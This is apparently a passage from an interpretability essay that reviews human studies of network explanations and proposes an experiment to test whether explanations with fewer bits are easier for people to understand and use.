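The experiments on people used amoebas, coloured lights, aliens, apartments and plays, not features, circuits or text from a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Ayonrinde and colleagues and Gao and colleagues read their short explanations themselves to judge whether they made sense, while Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model. None of these teams tested whether people understood a shorter explanation of a network better than a longer one of the same network. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well feature labels fitted, but did not compare short and long versions.

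A direct test would compare two equally faithful explanations of the same network, one shorter than the other. Half of the participants would first learn the concepts that the shorter explanation uses. Within each half, some people would get the shorter explanation and the rest would get the longer one. Everyone would then predict what the network does with new inputs, including some on which it makes mistakes.

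*Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* compares a short decision tree, a complete tree and a table of risks by how many attempts people need to learn each one, how many errors they make in applying it, and how well they remember it. Measuring these as well as the time people take would distinguish explanations that are quick to read from those that people can use and remember.

Researchers could even measure the result in bits, using a version of the online code in which a person replaces the probe. Before seeing each of the network's answers, participants would state how probable they think it is. An answer they gave a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, and one they gave 90% takes 0.15 bits. If someone with the first explanation gives the correct answer a probability of 50% in the first 10 of 40 cases and 90% in the rest, the total is about 14.6 bits. If someone with the second explanation needs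 20 cases to reach 90%, the total is about 23 bits. The difference measures how much more the first explanation helped, and nobody has to write down the participants' concepts.

Such data might also help researchers build a code that ranks explanations as people do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* presents Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychological experiments. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, accounted for 87% of the variation in people's response times, compared with 75% for the general-purpose model Llama. Both figures include differences between individuals that the analysis fits separately, and neither concerns the length of explanations. But they suggest that a code fitted to human data can track human effort better than one fitted to general text.

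If both groups in the direct test did better with the explanation that is shorter when only the network is counted, researchers could reasonably use that count without specifying a receiver. If the trained group did better with the shorter explanation and the untrained group with the longer one, as the experiment by Tano and colleagues would suggest, researchers would have to calculate length separately for each kind of receiver. If neither count predicted which explanation people understood, minimising bits would be a poor way to choose explanations for people, though it might still be useful for machines.
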